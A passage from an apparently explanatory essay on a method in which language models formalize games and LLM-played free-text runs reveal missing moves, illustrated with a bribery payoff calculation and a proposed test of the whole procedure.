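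The procedure can still miss things, because open-ended runs may not include a rare move and random test games may not trigger a rare rule. The choice of players may matter more than the number of runs. In one of Aguilar Martín's hidden-information games, a test with 2,000 random playthroughs failed to expose an error, but replacing one of them with a playthrough by a competent planner exposed it. The open-ended runs should therefore include players with a strong incentive to beat the current solution.

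The game master's biases can also enter the formal game through the payoffs of the new moves. Suppose Ben loses 5 points and still keeps to the quota if the inspector refuses his bribe. Against the original equilibrium, he gets 83.3 points if the bribe is accepted, 68.3 if it is refused, and 73.3 if he doesn't offer one. He therefore gains from offering a bribe only if the inspector accepts more than a third of the time. If the game master's inspector accepted 60% of offers but the true rate were 20%, the solution would wrongly include bribery. As with the detection rate, the researcher should solve the game for a range of acceptance rates.

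Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. G-Sim comes closest because it repeatedly revises a program's structure, but it responds to errors in predicting data, not to moves that players invent. Gemp and colleagues searched for new tones of voice, added them to a game as strategies and solved it again, but they had chosen the kind of move in advance.

A first test could use a game whose complete rules are known. Researchers would delete one decisive move from the description, have a language model formalize the rest, and let players play a free-text version whose game master has the full rules. They could then measure how many runs pass before the move appears, how often the reviewers recognise it, and how close the repaired game's equilibrium is to the original's. Repeating the test with moves of different rarity would show how rare a move can be before the method fails.
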